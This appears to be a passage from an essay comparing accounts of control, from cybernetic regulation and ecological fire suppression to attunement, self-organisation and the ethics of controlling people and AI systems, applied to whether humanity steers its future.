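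Reaching a state is also easier than staying there, and a civilisation would achieve little by passing through a good state briefly. In the table's second row, room A needs one more degree of heat an hour to stay at 20°C, while room B needs 3.5 to stay at 17°C. If the owner sets the dial for room A, room B drops to 14.5°C within an hour. Cowan and colleagues point out that a controller can't hold more variables at chosen values than it has independent inputs.

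Controllability requires only that suitable inputs exist, not sensing, a goal or correction. A locked safe is controllable in this sense even if everyone has forgotten the combination. Using the inputs to reach a target may still require sensing, because the calculation behind them can be wrong. If room B in the last row keeps 88 per cent of its warmth instead of 89, the calculated heating leaves it at 14°C instead of 17°C, and the owner will need a thermometer to find out.

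By this standard, humanity has never controlled its future, since nobody could take the world to any possible state. Hardly anyone has controlled even a garden in this sense, so it can't be what people fear losing. Even if suitable inputs existed, that wouldn't help much. Liu and Barabási write that control usually requires an accurate map of the network, a mathematical description of how each part behaves, and the ability to influence some of the parts. They cite an estimate that maps of protein interactions in human cells cover less than 20 per cent of possible interactions. A map of society would also have the problem Lucas described, that people respond to the policy.

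### Setting goals and achieving them

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. Winning the lottery doesn't count, because it is possible but not reliable. Their definition puts less weight than Dennett's on power over other things. In their example, a farmer who can't cook will go hungry however good the harvest is. They also name four things that anyone in control needs.

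Another definition of control is the ability to set and change goals. Observers can infer a group's goals from its behaviour, even if the group never states them. For example, mathematicians' behaviour shows that their field aims to discover mathematical truths, although nobody formally set that goal. This helps the case that humanity has control, since humanity has no procedure for adopting goals. But observers can also infer goals that a group doesn't have. Someone who watched people burn more coal decade after decade might infer that humanity wanted a warmer planet. How people respond to obstacles is better evidence of their goals. When a harvest fails, people look for food elsewhere. When the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet in the early 1990s, nobody tried to restore the lost warming, which suggests that warming was not a goal.

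Anyone in control also needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Chin and colleagues compare several such loops, including the "plan, do, check, act" cycle that managers use and the military's "observe, orient, decide, act". They argue that acting once, or at fixed intervals, is often not enough because the environment keeps changing. This is feedback regulation, though they don't call it that. They reject the premise that control is feedback but agree that control in a changing environment requires it.

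Requisite variety, Ashby's requirement that a regulator have enough different responses, is the part of their account closest to the cybernetics already described. They use it to show how people can lose control to AI systems without those systems gaining any. For example, if people submit AI-generated evidence to a court faster than its staff can check it, the court may no longer be able to reach its goal of deciding cases fairly, even if no AI system has goals involving the court or power over it.

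The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit together. A delivery company can't deliver on time unless its drivers aim to arrive on time with the right parcels. Goals can conflict between levels, as when a driver would rather go home early, or between parts at the same level. They can also conflict over time, when a short-term goal undermines a long-term one.

Humanity probably does worst on this requirement. Two countries can each set the goal of being better armed than last year, monitor their progress and reliably achieve it, yet both end up less safe. They control their arsenals but not their safety. A thermostat working alone never has this problem, so the simple cybernetic picture leaves this requirement out.

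Chin and colleagues insist that a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. A taxi passenger has no control over the steering and little over the route, but still controls the destination. Similarly, a company that lets AI agents choose its suppliers has lost some low-level control, but it may keep control of what it makes as long as it can still notice bad choices and change the instructions. When a company replaces its staff with AI systems, its owners may gain control over production while the staff lose control over their working lives.

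This improves on treating control as something that humanity either has or lacks. But Chin and colleagues give no rule for adding up gains and losses. If a million workers lose control of their jobs and a thousand owners gain control of their companies, the framework doesn't determine whether humanity as a whole has more control or less.

Chin and colleagues' definition also leaves "realistic" to the context and to whoever sets the goals. A prisoner who wants only what the prison allows might achieve every goal and so seem fully in control. Chin and colleagues can reply that the prisoner has lost the ability to set goals in most areas of life, which they count as a partial loss of control. That is a good reply, but it makes the amount of control depend on how many different goals a person could achieve, as well as how reliably they could achieve them. The definition then comes close to Dennett's,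 which includes a range of states that the controller could choose.

### Attunement

Watson and Brezovec (2025) make the most radical proposal, which is to stop talking about control. Their argument, which Chin and colleagues summarise and answer, starts from Luhmann's view that an outsider can disturb a social system but never instruct it. They compare politics to a turbulent ecology and call control a collapsing fantasy. They recommend replacing it with "attunement", which means intervening in ways that the system's own logic can absorb and carry forward.

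Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is much the same as control under another name. Someone who practises attunement observes how a system works, shapes its conditions and nudges it instead of issuing orders. They count this as indirect control, like a company's control over drivers when it sets their incentives. They also warn that people who give up the word "control" lose a way to distinguish someone who can steer a system towards a goal from someone who can't.

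Their reply is mostly convincing. A teacher who wants to attune her lessons to a class has to watch how the pupils respond (sensing) and try something else when they stop listening (correction). She also needs some idea of what she wants to achieve, or she couldn't tell a good response from a bad one.

Control and attunement may still differ when the system resists. A controller keeps the goal and changes the method, whereas a person practising attunement may change the goal. For example, a teacher might drop the planned topic after finding that the class cares about a different one. Chin and colleagues also allow for changing goals, but if every change of goal counts as control, a person who always gives in to others will appear to control them. The difference matters for humanity's future because people who always adjusted to whatever markets and technology produce would be following those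 processes instead of steering them, even if adjusting might be wise in some cases.

### Forests without fires

A more practical criticism comes from ecology, where C. S. Holling and Gary Meffe argued in 1996 that managers who suppress natural variation often make an ecosystem less resilient, so that it eventually fails on a larger scale. They called this the pathology of natural resource management.

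Fire suppression is their clearest example. Firefighters in fire-prone forests became very good at putting out small fires, so dead wood and undergrowth built up. Suppose a forest gains one unit of fuel a year and burns every ten years, so each fire consumes ten units. If firefighters put out six fires in a row and the seventh escapes, it has 70 units to burn, and it may kill mature trees that would have survived the smaller fires.

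Their other cases follow a similar pattern. In eastern Canada, spraying against the spruce budworm, a caterpillar that eats conifers, saved trees for the paper industry but left larger areas of mature forest vulnerable to the next outbreak. On dry grasslands, steady cattle grazing favoured productive grasses over drought-resistant ones, so a drought could do more harm. Salmon hatcheries increased the catch and encouraged more fishing, which left the industry relying on a few hatchery stocks as wild ones declined.

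In each case, managers successfully regulated one thing, such as the number of fires, for years. But they either didn't measure or didn't act on a slower change, such as in the amount of fuel. Holling and Meffe thought early success made this worse, because agencies cut research and monitoring and concentrated on efficiency. Like Ashby's error-controlled regulators, the agencies learned less as they became more successful. Success also led the public to depend on the protection and demand more of it.

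These cases are evidence against regulating the wrong variable more than against regulation itself. Managers can burn a forest in small patches, which increases the number of fires but keeps the fuel low. This still requires a goal, measurements of the fuel and a response to them, but the good set has changed from "no fires" to something like "a forest that can recover from fires". Holling had long recommended adaptive management, in which managers treat each policy as an experiment, monitor its effects and revise it. This is a feedback loop that also tests the model behind the policy.

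Holling and Meffe chose cases in which control had failed, so their cases don't show how often suppression backfires. Chlorine has kept bacteria out of city water for about a century without leading to a worse epidemic. Anyone who argues that preventing small wars or recessions makes larger ones inevitable therefore needs to identify what builds up in the meantime, as fuel does in a forest when fires are suppressed. Adaptive management is also limited by its reliance on learning from failed policies, which a forester can do by trying different policies on different hillsides but nobody could do after a failure that ended civilisation.

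### Working with self-organisation

Kimmel (2023), in *Inviting systemic self-organization*, takes a similar approach to therapy, organisations, politics and other systems whose parts continually affect one another. Order can arise in such systems without anyone directing them, and interventions may fade, or take effect late or far from where they were made. Kimmel concludes that a skilled regulator imposes constraints that let the system organise itself in a better way, rather than forcing it into place.

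A roundabout is a simple example. The shape of the road and one rule about giving way constrain drivers, who then sort themselves out without a police officer telling each one when to go. Once built, the roundabout works without sensing anything, although drivers watch each other. The engineer still needs a goal, such as fewer crashes, and has to check accident figures to see whether the design needs changing.

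In Kimmel's account, regulators still have to stay in contact with the system as it changes, judge each decision against an overall aim and adjust as they go, because every intervention alters the situation for the next one. Kimmel drops the idea of control as overpowering a system, but what remains is regulation as cybernetics defines it.

Kimmel reviews experiments that give some reason for modesty. Since the late 1970s, psychologists have asked people to run simulated companies, aid projects and towns, with about 2,000 variables in one simulation. Even well-educated participants did badly. They dealt with superficial problems, oversteered, and became overconfident or frustrated. But most participants had no experience with the systems they managed, and researchers have done comparatively little to test whether experts do better. Kimmel's own proposal is theoretical and includes no test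 of whether regulators who use constraints get better results.

A constraint can also produce order that serves nobody's purpose. *Self-organization and Self-governance* distinguishes a system that coordinates its parts to pursue goals it has formulated from a collection of parts that each act on their own. It argues that any adequate science of complex systems needs this distinction, although some scientists and philosophers suspect that central control is always an illusion that self-organisation will eventually explain away. A traffic jam and a convoy are both orderly patterns of vehicles, but only the convoy is going where someone decided it should. Markets and languages show that humanity organises itself, but replacing "control" with "self-organisation" would leave open whether humanity also governs itself.

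### Control over whom

The proposals above concern what control is or how to exercise it, while Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks when control is good. People judge control very differently depending on what is being controlled, though writers on AI often assume that more control is better. Self-control, for example, is usually a virtue, while control over another person can be a serious wrong, as in slavery.

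Nyholm applies this to machines. A humanoid robot represents a person, so wanting complete control over the robot may represent something bad in itself, even if the robot feels nothing. If an AI system is more like an extension of its user's mind, controlling it could be a form of self-control and therefore good. Chin and colleagues cite a reply by Vacek (2023), who holds that limited but considerable control over AI systems is desirable. That seems right where a system could harm people, because stopping a robot from hurting someone is nothing like enslaving it.

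C. S. Lewis warned that control of humanity's future may amount to some people's control over others. A government that monitors dissent, compares it with a target of zero and arrests dissenters has a goal, a sensor and a means of correction. It is a regulator by any of the definitions in cybernetics, even though most of its citizens would be better off if it lost control.
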